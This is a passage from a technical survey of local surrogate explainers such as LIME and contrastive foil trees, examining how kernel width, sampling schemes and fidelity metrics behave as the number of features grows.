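At 13 features, the largest number in the foil tree's validation, a width of 1 still leaves the equivalent of about 770 points. At 50 features, almost none remain. A value below 1 means that the sample is far too small for the weighted averages to stabilize, though an actual sample can't have such a value because at least one point always counts. To keep the equivalent of 1,000 points, an analyst would need about 1.3 million queries at 50 features and 1.8 billion at 100.

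The formula applies to very large samples, and a single run can look better than it is. With 50 features and 5,000 points, the count is typically closer to 20 than to the formula's 4, because the sample usually lacks the rare points close to the instance that would take most of the weight.

The loss also brings little benefit. Weighting unit noise with a kernel of width 1 is equivalent to sampling with a noise of 0.71 per feature and no kernel. At 50 features, the weighting reduces the typical distance from 7.1 to 5.0 but loses more than 99.9% of the sample. Sampling with the smaller noise from the start would give the same distance without losing any of the sample.

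The default width avoids the loss by sacrificing locality. With 100 features, a typical point lies 10 units away and has a weight of 0.41, and 95% of weights lie between 0.32 and 0.52. The weights differ so little that the surrogate approximates the black box over the sampler's whole range.

An example from Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, shows why both ends of this trade-off matter. Their black box computes

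$$f(x) = \begin{cases} a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0, \\ a_3x_3 + a_4x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0. \end{cases}$$

For an instance with $x_6 = -1$, only the first two features matter, so a good local explanation should leave out the third. Suppose the black box has 20 features and an analyst fits a weighted linear surrogate to points around this instance. The surrogate's coefficient for $x_3$ is $a_3$ times the weighted share of points with $x_6 > 0$. At LIME's default width, this share is 15%. A width of 1 reduces it to 8%, and a width of 0.5 reduces it to 1.3%, which most users would accept. But at a width of 0.5, 5,000 points are equivalent to only 0.2 of a point by the formula. More queries at the default width would not reduce the 15%, because it is not sampling error. Amoukou and Brunel likewise find that LIME gives weight to locally irrelevant features even when the features are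 independent and the computation is exact.

A tree could in principle avoid the mistake by splitting on $x_6$ first, but a greedy learner does this only if that split alone improves the fit. If the two formulas have the same average output over the sampled points, a single split on $x_6$ at zero does not reduce the squared error.

### Garreau and von Luxburg's analysis of LIME

Two theoretical papers by the same two researchers describe what LIME computes as the sample grows. In both, the surrogate is a linear model whose only input for each feature is whether a point falls into the same interval, or bin, as the instance.

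In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) study a simplified version of LIME that samples points from a normal distribution around the data's average. When the black box is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to those of the black box, and features the black box does not use get a coefficient of about zero. In one simulation, the black box was $10x_1 - 10x_2$ and there were ten features. LIME correctly ignored the other eight, but at a width of 1 the two relevant coefficients were 11.4 and −4.1, although both features matter equally. Reducing the width to 0.53 made the coefficient of $x_2$ zero, which removed a relevant feature from the explanation.

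Their formula for the average weight, with $\mu$ for the data's average and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the noise, is

$$\mathbb{E}[w] = \left(\frac{\nu^2}{\nu^2+\sigma^2}\right)^{d/2} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2}{2(\nu^2+\sigma^2)}\right).$$

The first factor shrinks exponentially with the number of features unless the width grows too. As Garreau and von Luxburg note, this quantity cancels out of the final coefficients, because multiplying all weights by the same number leaves the coefficients unchanged, but the unevenness of the weights does not cancel. The second factor reduces the effective sample size further when the sampler centres on the data's average instead of the instance. An ordinary instance with ten features lies about $\sqrt{10}$ from the average. At a width of 1, this lowers the effective sample size of the same 5,000 points from about 1,190 to about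 220.

In their second paper of that year, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe LIME's default settings for tabular data. The software divides each feature into four bins with equal shares of the data. For every new point, it picks a bin at random for each feature and then a value inside that bin. The distance between the point and the instance is the square root of the number of features on which they fall into different bins.

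Two consequences follow for high dimensions. First, the chance that a point shares all its bins with the instance is $4^{-d}$, or about one in a million at ten features, so a sample of 5,000 almost never contains such a point. Second, the default kernel barely penalises the others. Even a point that differs from the instance in every bin has a weight of $\exp(-d/(2 \cdot 0.5625\,d)) = 0.41$, for any number of features. (The paper gives the default width as $\sqrt{0.75d}$, which would raise this minimum to 0.51.)

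When the width is large, Garreau and von Luxburg show, the coefficient of feature $j$ approaches

$$\beta_j = \frac{4}{3}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[f \mid \text{feature } j \text{ in the instance's bin}\bigr] - \mathbb{E}[f]\Bigr).$$

Both averages cover the whole range of the other features. Suppose a bank grants a loan if income is in the upper half and debts are in the lowest quarter, and an applicant has low income and low debts. Across the sample, the bank grants one loan in eight. It grants none among points in the applicant's income bin, which gives income a coefficient of −0.17, and half among points with similarly low debts, which gives debts a coefficient of +0.50. The list therefore ranks debts well ahead of income, although the applicant needs only a higher income to get the loan.

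Despite such effects, Garreau and von Luxburg advise users to choose a large width and consider the default satisfactory, because smaller widths are worse. As the width approaches zero, all coefficients vanish, and at intermediate widths a coefficient can change sign. In wine data, they found a feature that counted for the prediction at one width and against it at another. The number of bins also affects the coefficients. With evenly spread data and an instance near the middle, using five bins instead of four brought all the coefficients in the explanation of a linear black box close to zero.

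The paper also states how many points guarantee a coefficient close to its theoretical value. The bound contains the factor $d^7 / c^{4d}$, where $d$ is the number of features and, with four bins, $c = \tfrac14 + \tfrac34 e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}$. At a fixed width $\nu$, $c$ is a constant below 1, so the required number of points grows exponentially with $d$. If the width grows like $\sqrt{d}$, the exponential part levels off, leaving $d^7$ and a logarithm. The bound is too large to be useful in practice, requiring more than $10^{16}$ points for ten features. In simulations with 10 and 20 features and a linear black box, 5,000 points were enough for the coefficients to match the theory.

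These results all concern linear surrogates. A local tree trained on the same points depends on the same sampler and weights, but it avoids the averaging over bins because, after splitting on debts, it can treat applicants with low debts separately.

### Recent measurements at different widths

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measured LIME's error at six kernel widths on five data sets while testing their own method. For each width, they drew 50,000 new points from a matching region around the instance and computed the root mean squared difference between the surrogate's and the black box's probabilities. The table shows LIME's results for three combinations of data set and black box. Naive Bayes is a simple probabilistic classifier.

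| Data set (features, as the paper counts them) | Black box | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | Default | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (9) | Neural network | 0.018 | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.242 | 0.465 |
| Breast cancer (32) | Neural network | 0.219 | 0.418 | 0.524 | 0.521 | 0.985 | 0.742 |
| Liver (11) | Naive Bayes | 0.047 | 0.449 | 0.296 | 0.088 | 0.025 | 0.023 |

On the breast cancer data, the error at the default width was 0.985. A surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5, since probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the default width, which exceeds 1 when there are two or more features, cannot count as truly local.

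The test is somewhat unfair to LIME at large widths because the kernel alone determines where the test points lie, while LIME's training points also depend on its sampler. If the features have a standard deviation of 1, then at the default width for 32 features, LIME's weighted points have a standard deviation of about 0.97 per feature, and the test points 4.2. Much of the error would then come from extending a straight line into regions where LIME had no points. But the error was already 0.52 at a width of 1, where the mismatch is much smaller.

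The pattern is reversed on the liver data, where the error is largest at a width of 0.3 and smallest at 4. So no single width suits every black box, and a rule based only on the number of features cannot find the right width. The low errors at a width of 0.1 are also weak evidence that a surrogate can provide a contrast, because a black box may hardly change over such a short distance, in which case even a constant surrogate has a low error.

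### Missing the boundary

Instead of using a kernel, an analyst can sample only nearby points and weight them equally, for example by drawing them uniformly from a ball of radius 1 around the instance. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at a distance of 0.5 from the instance.

| Features | Share of points beyond the boundary | Expected number among 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 980 |
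| 10 | 4.1% | 205 |
| 20 | 0.8% | 38 |
| 100 | 0.000004% | 0.0002 |

Few points sampled uniformly from a high-dimensional ball cross a boundary inside it, because each point's distance from the centre is spread over many features. The radius limits the sum of the squared changes, so in a ball of radius 1 with 100 features, each feature has a standard deviation of only about 0.1. A boundary 0.5 from the centre in one particular direction is then five standard deviations away, even though almost all the points lie close to the ball's surface.

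In *bLIMEy*, a guide to building local surrogates from interchangeable parts, Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) warn that a surrogate can be meaningful only if the sampled points belong to more than one class or at least have clearly different probabilities. State and colleagues' missing rules show that a neighbourhood can fail this test even when the sampler varies only three features. When points are sampled from a ball in 100 features, failure is practically certain.

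If the noise is instead normal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 per feature, a point's movement towards a flat boundary also has a standard deviation of 0.5, whichever way the boundary faces. A point therefore has a 16% chance of crossing a boundary 0.5 away, however many features there are. But the points lie farther from the instance as features are added. With 100 features, they are typically 5 units away, ten times as far as the boundary. Reducing the noise to 0.05 brings the typical distance down to 0.5, but the boundary is then ten standard deviations away and practically no sample will cross it.

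The 16% figure also depends on having a single flat boundary. Suppose the black box grants a loan only if an applicant meets 100 conditions, one per feature, and this applicant meets each with a margin of 0.5. With a noise of 0.5, a sampled applicant still meets any one condition 84% of the time, but meets all of them only 3 times in 100 million. The sample again contains a single class, and the missing class is the fact, a granted loan. With ten conditions, 18% of the points would still belong to that class. A noise level that works for one black box can therefore fail for another with the same number of features, and the analyst does not know in advance which kind of boundary surrounds the instance.

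### What this does to a greedy tree

An irrelevant feature does not have to separate the classes perfectly to win a split by accident. It only needs a higher gain than the relevant features. For yes/no features and a node with $n$ equally weighted points in two classes, statistical theory gives an approximate distribution for the gain $G$ of an irrelevant feature:

$$2n \ln(2)\, G \;\sim\; \chi^2_1 ,$$

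the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. With 100 points at the node, the best of 10 irrelevant features typically has a gain of 0.024. The best of 100 has 0.053, and the best of 1,000 has 0.083. Numerical features do worse, since each one offers many possible thresholds.

Suppose a relevant feature splits the node into equal halves, with 30% foil points in one half and 50% in the other, for a gain of 0.030. With 100 irrelevant features and only 100 points, one of the irrelevant features will usually have a higher gain by chance and enter the contrastive rule. With 1,000 points, the highest gain among the irrelevant features falls to 0.005, and the tree selects the relevant feature almost every time.

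The best accidental gain depends much more on the number of points than on the number of features. Going from 10 irrelevant features to 1,000 multiplies it by 3.4, whereas losing nine tenths of the points multiplies it by ten. With a fixed-width kernel, the effective sample shrinks by more than nine tenths as the number of features grows from 2 to 20. Irrelevant features therefore make sampling less reliable mostly indirectly, by increasing the distance and so reducing the weights.

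Each split in the tree reduces the effective sample further. At ten features, a kernel width of 1 reduces 5,000 points to the equivalent of 1,190. If each split divides the weight evenly, a node has the equivalent of about 150 points after three splits and 37 after five. At 50 features, the equivalent of about 20 points would fall to two or three after three splits. A minimum leaf size does not prevent this if the software counts points instead of weights, because a leaf may hold hundreds of points of which only one has appreciable weight. TREPAN counters the halving by querying the network for new cases at every node, but a kernel would discount those cases just as severely.

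The tree's choice of features also becomes unreliable when the black box uses every feature a little. If a flat boundary passes through the instance and depends equally on $d$ features, a split on any one of them gains 0.03 when $d = 10$ but only 0.003 when $d = 100$. With 100 features, each gain is so small that the learner's choice among them depends largely on chance, even with 1,000 points. A rule with two conditions then includes two features and omits 98 others that matter just as much, and a second sample could easily produce a different pair.

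### How far a low effective dimension helps

The usual reply is that real problems have fewer dimensions than features, because the black box may depend on only a few of its inputs or the data may lie close to a surface with few dimensions. These are separate claims that address different parts of the problem.

Suppose first that only three of 100 features affect the black box. With a noise of 0.5 and no kernel, sampled points lie about 5 units from the instance overall but only about 0.9 away on the three features that matter. The concentration of distances is harmless here because changing the other 97 features doesn't change any label, and 16% of the points still cross a boundary 0.5 away. Accidental splits are rare near the top of the tree, since splitting on the best of the 97 irrelevant features gains only about 0.001 when a node has 5,000 points. They become more common further down,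 where a node may have only 100 points.

The reply does not solve the kernel's problem, because the kernel measures distance over all 100 features. Two points that agree on the three relevant features can therefore have very different weights. At a width equal to the noise, 5,000 points are still equivalent to 0.003 of a point. Measuring distance over only the three relevant features would raise that to 3,250. Sampling from a ball does not improve either. The irrelevant features account for most of a point's distance from the center, so the share of points beyond the boundary stays at 4 in 100 million.

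Removing the irrelevant features would solve both problems, and Sokol and colleagues consider some dimensionality reduction necessary when a tabular surrogate works directly on the original features. But someone must first identify the irrelevant features using evidence from the same black box. The relevant features can also differ between regions of the feature space. In Amoukou and Brunel's example, a switch feature selects between two formulas that each use two features. The whole black box therefore uses five features, and a wide neighbourhood mixes points from both sides of the switch.

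Beyer and colleagues generated points with up to 100 features. Each feature was a fixed mixture of the same two random numbers, so all the points lay on a plane, and the distances between them behaved as in two dimensions regardless of the number of features. Real data seem to fall between this case and truly high-dimensional data. In a collection of about 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers, the nearest neighbour stood out reasonably well for most queries. But for 15% of queries, at least half of the collection lay within three times the distance to the nearest image. On two other real data sets, a standard method for estimating the underlying dimension failed, and Beyer and colleagues suspect that these data really were high-dimensional.

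Even when the data lie on a plane, a sampler that adds independent noise to each feature moves points off it. With 100 features and a noise of 0.5, a point moves about 0.7 within the plane and 4.9 away from it, so 98% of the squared distance is away from the data. LIME's default sampler has the same weakness because, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out, it treats features as independent, however strongly they correlate in the training data. The labels of such points describe how the black box handles combinations of features absent from its training data, and the tree may place its splits to fit those labels. A low-dimensional surface therefore helps only if the samples stay on it, which requires learning its shape from real data or drawing the neighbourhood from the data themselves.

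## Sampling schemes and what each one repairs

Adding independent noise to an instance can leave a local tree with too little sample weight near the instance, no points from the foil class, or points unlike any real case. Most alternative samplers fix one of these problems but require extra queries or access to real data. Researchers have tested many of them only with linear surrogates, so how much they would help a tree is often unclear.

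### Four samplers around one flower

In an appendix to their guide, Sokol and colleagues compare four samplers on the Iris data. They use only sepal length and sepal width, with a random forest as the black box, and generate 150 points around the same flower with each sampler. One sampler draws from a normal distribution and another from a truncated normal distribution. Normal Class Discovery also draws normal noise but looks for points from other classes. MixUp averages the instance $x$ with a real flower $x'$:

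$$z = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\,x', \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1 .$$

The plain and truncated normal samplers can miss the nearest decision boundary if the instance is far from it, which Sokol and colleagues think may be common in high dimensions. MixUp depends less on the number of features because each point lies on a line between the instance and a real case. Suppose a third of the real cases belong to the foil, the boundary is halfway along each line, and the sampler draws $\lambda$ uniformly. Then one point in six gets the foil label, whether there are two features or 200. MixUp needs only one query per point, but it requires real data and cannot average categories such as job titles.

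Sokol and colleagues also note that training has to account for the samples containing far more points from some classes than from others. One option is to give the rarer class more weight. If 50 of 5,000 points belong to the foil, a weight of 99 for each of them balances the classes. But this reduces the effective sample size to 198 and distorts the leaves' predictions. A leaf with 10 foil points and 500 others would predict the foil, by a weight of 990 to 500, although the black box assigns only 2% of the leaf's points to the foil.

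Sampling more densely near the foil does not cause this distortion if the sampler keeps every new point regardless of its label. LORE's genetic search selects points by label, so the class shares in its tree's leaves can also be misleading.

### Centring the sample on the boundary

If noise around the instance misses the decision boundary, an analyst can find the boundary first and sample there. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, do this in three steps:

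1. Search: generate points in a ball around the instance, and enlarge the ball until the black box assigns one of them to another class. This is part of an earlier algorithm called Growing Spheres.
2. Sample: draw new points uniformly from a ball around the point found.
3. Fit: label the new points and train the surrogate on them.

If the boundary is roughly flat near the point found, about half of the new points fall on each side, regardless of the number of features. The method therefore fixes both the missed boundary and the class imbalance.

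Laugel and colleagues tested it by fitting linear surrogates to random forests, which served as the black boxes. They used an artificial data set with two features ("half-moons") and the numerical features of four public data sets. The data set with the most features, on the popularity of online news articles, has nearly 60. They scored each surrogate on points from a small ball around the instance, not around the boundary point. The score is the AUC, the probability that the surrogate ranks a random point of one class above a random point of the other.

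| Data set | LIME | LIME with a narrower kernel | Boundary-centred sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The boundary-centred sample scored highest on every data set, and on the four public ones a narrower kernel made little difference. Sokol and colleagues object that these experiments ran LIME without its binning of features, which is part of how LIME keeps its explanations local, so the comparison is weak evidence about LIME with its usual settings. The AUC is also undefined when all the test points belong to one class, and Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that a small test ball may not reach the boundary. If they left such instances out, the averages cover only instances close to a boundary.

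The search becomes less accurate in high dimensions. Suppose the boundary is flat and 0.5 from the instance, and the search tries 1,000 points at each radius, increasing the radius by 0.1 each time. With two features, it finds the other class almost as soon as the radius passes 0.5. With 100 features, it typically doesn't find the other class until the radius reaches about 1.5, after some 15,000 queries. The point it finds is 0.5 from the instance in the direction of the boundary and about 1.4 sideways.

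One remedy is to set the features back to the instance's values one at a time, keeping each reset that leaves the new class unchanged. If the boundary depends on only a few features, about 100 more queries would remove most of the sideways movement.

### What a boundary sample leaves out

A surrogate trained on a sample drawn near the decision boundary describes the black box's behaviour there rather than around the instance. Suppose an applicant has an income of 15 and the black box grants loans to people with incomes above 30. A tree trained on incomes between 28 and 32 locates the threshold precisely. It also puts the applicant in the leaf "income at most 30", although the sample contains no evidence about how the black box treats people with incomes near 15.

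This matters little if the user asks why the bank did not grant the loan, because the answer lies at the boundary. It matters more for a factual rule, or for a user who wants to know which features affect the probability of refusal at an income of 15.

The boundary point may also differ from the applicant on many other features. If one of those features determines which of two formulas the model uses, as in Amoukou and Brunel's example, the tree may describe a boundary that does not exist for this applicant. An analyst can detect this by changing the applicant's features only as the rule requires and querying the black box once.

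With more than two classes, the nearest boundary may border a class other than the foil. If the user asks why a flower is Setosa and not Virginica, the search will probably find Versicolor first, and a small ball around that point may contain no Virginica, which would leave the foil tree without a foil-leaf. The search should continue until it finds the foil, even if this takes more queries.

*On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) raises the possibility that a surrogate needs several boundary points in different directions, and notes that it is unclear how large the ball should be. For a tree, each additional direction could add a foil-leaf and so another contrastive rule. With a single small ball, an applicant who could get the loan with either a higher income or another job would learn of only one of these options.

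### Pairs on either side of the boundary

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) looks for many boundary points instead of one. It first generates 150 starting points by adding noise to the instance, shortening any noise vector longer than 0.2 to exactly that length. With six or more features, almost every vector has to be shortened, so nearly all the starting points lie exactly 0.2 from the instance.

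From each starting point, the program searches for a small change that makes the black box return another class. It then searches from the new point for a small change that restores the original class. The two resulting points lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary. The program trains a logistic regression on the 300 points from these 150 pairs.

Khadka and colleagues tested four search methods on six public data sets with 6 to 54 features and three kinds of neural network, which gives 18 combinations. Three of the methods need the network's gradients, which show how its output responds to tiny changes in each feature, so they do not treat the network as a black box. The fourth, HopSkipJump, only submits inputs and observes outputs. Fidelity is R-squared, averaged over all combinations:

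| Method | Average R-squared |
|---|---|
| ABLE with gradients (three variants) | 0.880 to 0.906 |
| ABLE with HopSkipJump | 0.831 |
| CALIME, which samples according to estimated causal relationships | 0.612 |
| US-LIME, which prefers points where the black box is uncertain | 0.516 |
| LIME | 0.502 |

With HopSkipJump, ABLE scored higher than all the competing methods in 12 of the 18 combinations, including all three on Covertype, the data set with 54 features. This is encouraging for true black boxes, but the scores come from different tests. Khadka and colleagues evaluated each method on points from its own neighbourhood, and LIME's neighbourhood is much wider than ABLE's.

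The fastest variant needs at least 450 predictions to label the starting points and check the result of both searches, and it also needs gradients. Khadka and colleagues report 300 queries for it, compared with 5,000 for LIME, but 300 is the number of training points. The HopSkipJump variant took about twenty times as long as LIME. They report no query count for that variant, and running time is only a rough substitute.

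These pairs may suit a linear surrogate much better than a tree. Suppose the bank grants a loan when income exceeds debts by more than 20, so the boundary runs diagonally. The two points in a pair have almost the same income and debts. Any threshold on income therefore leaves nearly equal numbers of both classes on each side, and a greedy learner gains almost nothing from that split.

If the points instead fill a disc around the boundary (with income and debts on the same scale), a split through the centre gives two sides in which 75% of the points belong to one class, for a gain of 0.19. Close pairs work well for a tree only if the boundary is parallel to an axis, and then they determine the threshold very precisely.

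### Drawing nearby points instead of reweighting distant ones

Other researchers keep the sample around the instance but avoid losing most of it to the kernel. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, build the kernel into the sampler. If the old sampler draws points with density $P(z)$ and the kernel gives them weights $\pi(z)$, the new sampler draws them with density

$$\tilde{P}(z) = \frac{\pi(z)\,P(z)}{\int \pi(t)\,P(t)\,dt}$$

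and weights them equally. With enough points, both methods give the same surrogate as long as the penalty on large coefficients is scaled to match. For normal noise and a normal kernel, this amounts to drawing narrower noise from the start, which keeps the whole sample.

Each point still requires one query. But the points are no closer to the boundary than the highly weighted points in the old sample, so a neighbourhood that contained only one class will still contain only one.

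Tan and colleagues tested linear surrogates on 100 ImageNet photographs and 100 film reviews. They divided each photograph into segments and compared the 20 most important segments across runs, with the same overlap score that Guidotti and colleagues used for LORE's rules. At LIME's default width for images, 0.25, LIME scored about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400.

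Part of this stability may be an artefact. In the version of GLIME that is equivalent to LIME, each segment stays visible with a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\sigma^2}} .$$

At $\sigma = 0.25$, the sampler hides a given segment only about once in nine million draws. With 20 segments and 1,000 samples, nearly every run would contain only copies of the original image. Such runs match each other but contain no information about which segments matter.

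The published scores fit this explanation. With 1,024 samples, agreement was 0.998 at a width of 0.25 but 0.772 at 0.5 and 0.661 at 5. Another version of GLIME, which adds normal noise, scored about 0.91 at all three widths, so its stability does not depend on such copies.

Tan and colleagues also derive how many samples are enough. For LIME, their bound contains a factor of $2^{8d}$, where $d$ is the number of features. For GLIME, the bound replaces this factor with $d^5 e^{4/\sigma^2}$ and a logarithm. Removing the exponential growth in $d$ is an improvement, but at a width of $\sigma = 0.25$, $e^{4/\sigma^2}$ is still about $6 \cdot 10^{27}$.

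In tests by Khadka and colleagues, GLIME's average fidelity on tabular data was 0.502, the same as LIME's, although the GLIME paper says the method should extend readily to such data.

### N-ball sampling and a surrogate that can bend

HF-LIME, the method Shrestha and colleagues propose, also draws points directly from the distribution it needs. It borrows N-ball sampling from an earlier method, LEMON. For each point, the program draws a random direction and then a distance $r$ with a density proportional to $K(r)\,r^{n-1}$, where $K$ is the kernel and $n$ the number of features. The factor $r^{n-1}$ accounts for the greater volume at larger distances.

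N-ball sampling can place points far from the instance. With a normal kernel, it amounts to adding normal noise with a standard deviation equal to the kernel width and cutting off the farthest points. At LIME's default width and 32 features, a typical point is 24 units from the instance, while two real cases are typically only about 8 units apart if each feature has a standard deviation of 1.

HF-LIME then fits a surrogate made of hinge functions. A hinge such as $\max(0, \text{income} - 30)$ is zero up to an income of 30 and rises in a straight line above it, so the surrogate can change slope at a threshold. LEMON fits a linear model to the same kind of sample, so the sampler's effect can be separated from the surrogate's. The table shows the root mean squared error at a width of 1 with a neural network as the black box.

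| Data set (features, as the paper counts them) | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (9) | 0.068 | 0.061 | 0.055 |
| Liver (11) | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.220 |
| Wine (13) | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
| Credit (15) | 0.269 | 0.250 | 0.234 |
| Breast cancer (32) | 0.521 | 0.295 | 0.254 |

The new sampler accounts for most of the improvement on breast cancer, while the hinge functions matter more on Wine and Liver. Over all widths and black boxes, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's. Part of LEMON's advantage over LIME comes from the test points, which follow the same distribution as LEMON's training points but a different one from LIME's. But LEMON did better than HF-LIME at the default width on breast cancer, with an error of 0.228 against 0.287.

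The surrogates with the lowest errors do not necessarily give good contrastive explanations. With naive Bayes on breast cancer at the default width, LEMON and HF-LIME both had an error of 0.001. Most likely, the sampled points lay so far from the instance that the black box gave nearly all of them the same probability. A surrogate that always predicted that value would have an equally low error but offer no contrast.

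A hinge marks the value at which the surrogate's slope changes, which may be well inside one class rather than at the boundary between classes. To get a contrastive rule from HF-LIME, an analyst would have to calculate where the sum of all the hinges crosses the decision threshold, and many combinations of feature changes usually reach it.

### Keeping to realistic cases

All the noise samplers above can produce cases that never occur. Suppose a bank's applicants are between 20 and 60 years old and none started work before age 20. If a sampler draws age and years of employment separately and evenly from their ranges, half of its applicants will have worked for longer than is possible. With ten such pairs of features, only one sampled applicant in 1,024 will be possible on every pair. A model may behave differently on impossible cases than on real ones.

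The simplest way to avoid impossible cases is to use real ones. DLIME groups the training data into clusters, selects the cluster of the instance's nearest neighbours, and fits a linear model to it. The sample is the same every time, and the method queries the black box only to label the real cases. But Tan and colleagues warn that the result may be a poor local approximation. The cluster may contain few cases close to the instance, or none from the foil, and the method cannot generate more. Guidotti and colleagues found that trees fitted to the 100 nearest real cases did worse than trees fitted to generated neighbourhoods, particularly on counterfactual instances.

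Other methods learn the distribution of the data and draw new cases from it. One such method, MeLIME, described in a survey of LIME variants by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), offers several generators, including a kernel density estimate. Sampling from this estimate means picking a real case and adding noise to it. This yields as many points as the query budget allows, but with many features and few real cases, the noise must be either so small that the new points nearly copy real ones or so large that they become unrealistic again.

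ALIME uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each case into fewer numbers and reconstructs it. It measures distances between the compressed versions, so features that the compression discards no longer reduce a point's weight. On ImageNet photographs, Tan and colleagues found ALIME more stable than LIME but less stable than the version of GLIME that uses Gaussian noise.

*POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) uses larger generative models to vary celebrity portraits for a hair-colour classifier. One model, a normalizing flow, converts a portrait into a list of numbers and can convert the list back exactly. The program mixes this list with a random one and converts the result into a new face. Another sampler adds noise to the portrait and then removes it in a slightly random way.

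The generated images were scored by how far they departed from the training portraits, with lower scores meaning more realistic images. Real portraits left out of training scored 413, and images from the flow scored 398. Portraits with random segments blacked out, as LIME can do, scored 717, which was worse than the 640 for photographs of unrelated objects. Blacking out segments also made the classifier predict black hair more often, so these samples favoured one class.

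Generating 1,000 images took 2 seconds with simple replacement, about 5 seconds with the flow, and about 35 seconds with the noise-based sampler. The number of queries stays the same, but someone must first train a generative model on the black box's training data or on something similar.

To be informative, samples must be realistic and also vary enough to reach other classes, which often requires larger changes. Ademi and colleagues point out that a sampler could satisfy both realism and closeness by returning the original image. They chose the settings by inspecting generated images, which is difficult to do for tables with hundreds of columns.

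Sampling that follows the data can also make it harder to identify which feature the black box uses. In an example from Ademi and colleagues, if every blond celebrity had blue eyes, the sampler would change hair and eye color together, and the explanation would highlight both. They consider this useful for detecting such correlations.

Preserving correlations between features can be a drawback for a contrastive rule. Suppose a bank's black box uses age but not years of employment, and the sampler always changes the two together. A tree can then separate the classes equally well by either feature, so the rule given to a refused applicant may wrongly imply that longer employment would have helped. Sampling the features independently would expose the mistake, but it requires querying the black box about unrealistic applicants.

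### Segments, words and bins

Another way to cope with many features is to sample in a smaller representation. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, but LIME may represent it with a few dozen segments, and a text by the words present. Sokol and colleagues consider such a representation necessary for images and texts, because changing individual pixels or characters at random would be meaningless.

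Hiding segments of an image does not guarantee samples near the original. If a sampler hides each of 20 segments with probability one half, only about 2 images in 100,000 have at most one hidden segment. The partly hidden images may also look nothing like real ones, as in the portrait experiment.

Hiding parts of an input may also fail to produce the foil, which a contrastive explanation needs. Covering parts of a picture of a beetle may stop the black box from labelling it "beetle", but the new label will not necessarily be "fly". Removing words from a negative review may make it neutral but not positive. If no combination of hidden parts produces the foil, the tree will have no foil-leaf, however many queries the analyst makes. The analyst would need to change the input in another way, such as by replacing words or image segments with others.

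Tabular data need no separate interpretable representation. LIME's binning adds variation between runs because the program must draw a random value from each bin before querying the black box. Sokol and colleagues recommend sampling the original features first and simplifying them afterwards, provided the sampler is local. A decision tree makes the bins unnecessary because training sets its thresholds.

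### Which samplers have worked with trees

The table compares the surrogates and the largest problems in the main experiments.

| Sampler | Surrogate | Largest test | Needs besides queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball around a boundary point | linear | nearly 60 features | – |
| ABLE | logistic regression | 54 features | gradients, except with HopSkipJump |
| GLIME | linear | photographs in segments, film reviews | – |
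| HF-LIME | hinge functions | 32 features | – |
| POMELO | linear | portraits in a few dozen segments | a trained generative model |
| LORE's genetic search | tree | 128 features, artificial data | real data to draw feature values from |

In the table, the only tests on tabular data with more than 100 features used artificial data, and in those tests LORE_sa lost its advantage over LIME and SHAP. On tabular data, the other samplers were tested only with fewer than 60 features. The image experiments start with thousands of pixels, but their surrogates work with far fewer segments.

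LIMEtree combines trees with reduced representations, but Sokol and colleagues also trained a local tree on the original features of an artificial data set with two interlocking crescents. The tree predicted one class when the vertical feature was at most 0.609 and the horizontal feature was between 0.295 and 0.528. It followed the curved boundary well, while a linear surrogate assigned part of one crescent to the wrong class. A tree can therefore be worth using near a complicated boundary, but this data set had only two features, so almost any local sampler would have supplied enough points.

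For a foil tree with many features, it would be promising to search for the foil, reset unnecessary changes, and then sample around both the resulting boundary point and the instance. In the earlier example with 100 features, this would take about 15,000 queries for the search, 100 for the resets and perhaps 5,000 for each of the two samples. The sample around the instance would give the tree training data from that region, but a greedy learner could still approximate the boundary poorly if the boundary depends slightly on all 100 features.

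## How fidelity is measured and what a high score can hide

Most of the evidence on samplers and surrogates consists of fidelity scores, which depend on the formula and the points used to compute them. A poor choice of either can give a score of 0.98 or more to a tree that contains no contrastive rule.

### Four formulas and a rare foil

Let $b(z)$ and $t(z)$ be the classes that the black box and the tree give to a point $z$, and let $f(z)$ and $g(z)$ be the probabilities they assign to the foil. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of $n$ points on which the two classes match:

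$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl[\,t(z_i) = b(z_i)\,\bigr].$$

The F1 score concentrates on one class. For the foil, let TP be the number of points that both models assign to it, FP the number that only the tree does, and FN the number that only the black box does. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

so the points that both models assign to other classes have no effect on the score. For probabilities, a common choice is R-squared,

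$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \bigl(f(z_i) - g(z_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \bigl(f(z_i) - \bar f\,\bigr)^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the black box's average over the points. A surrogate that does worse than always predicting this average has a negative score. The kernel-weighted error, for which lower is better, is LIME's loss divided by the total weight:

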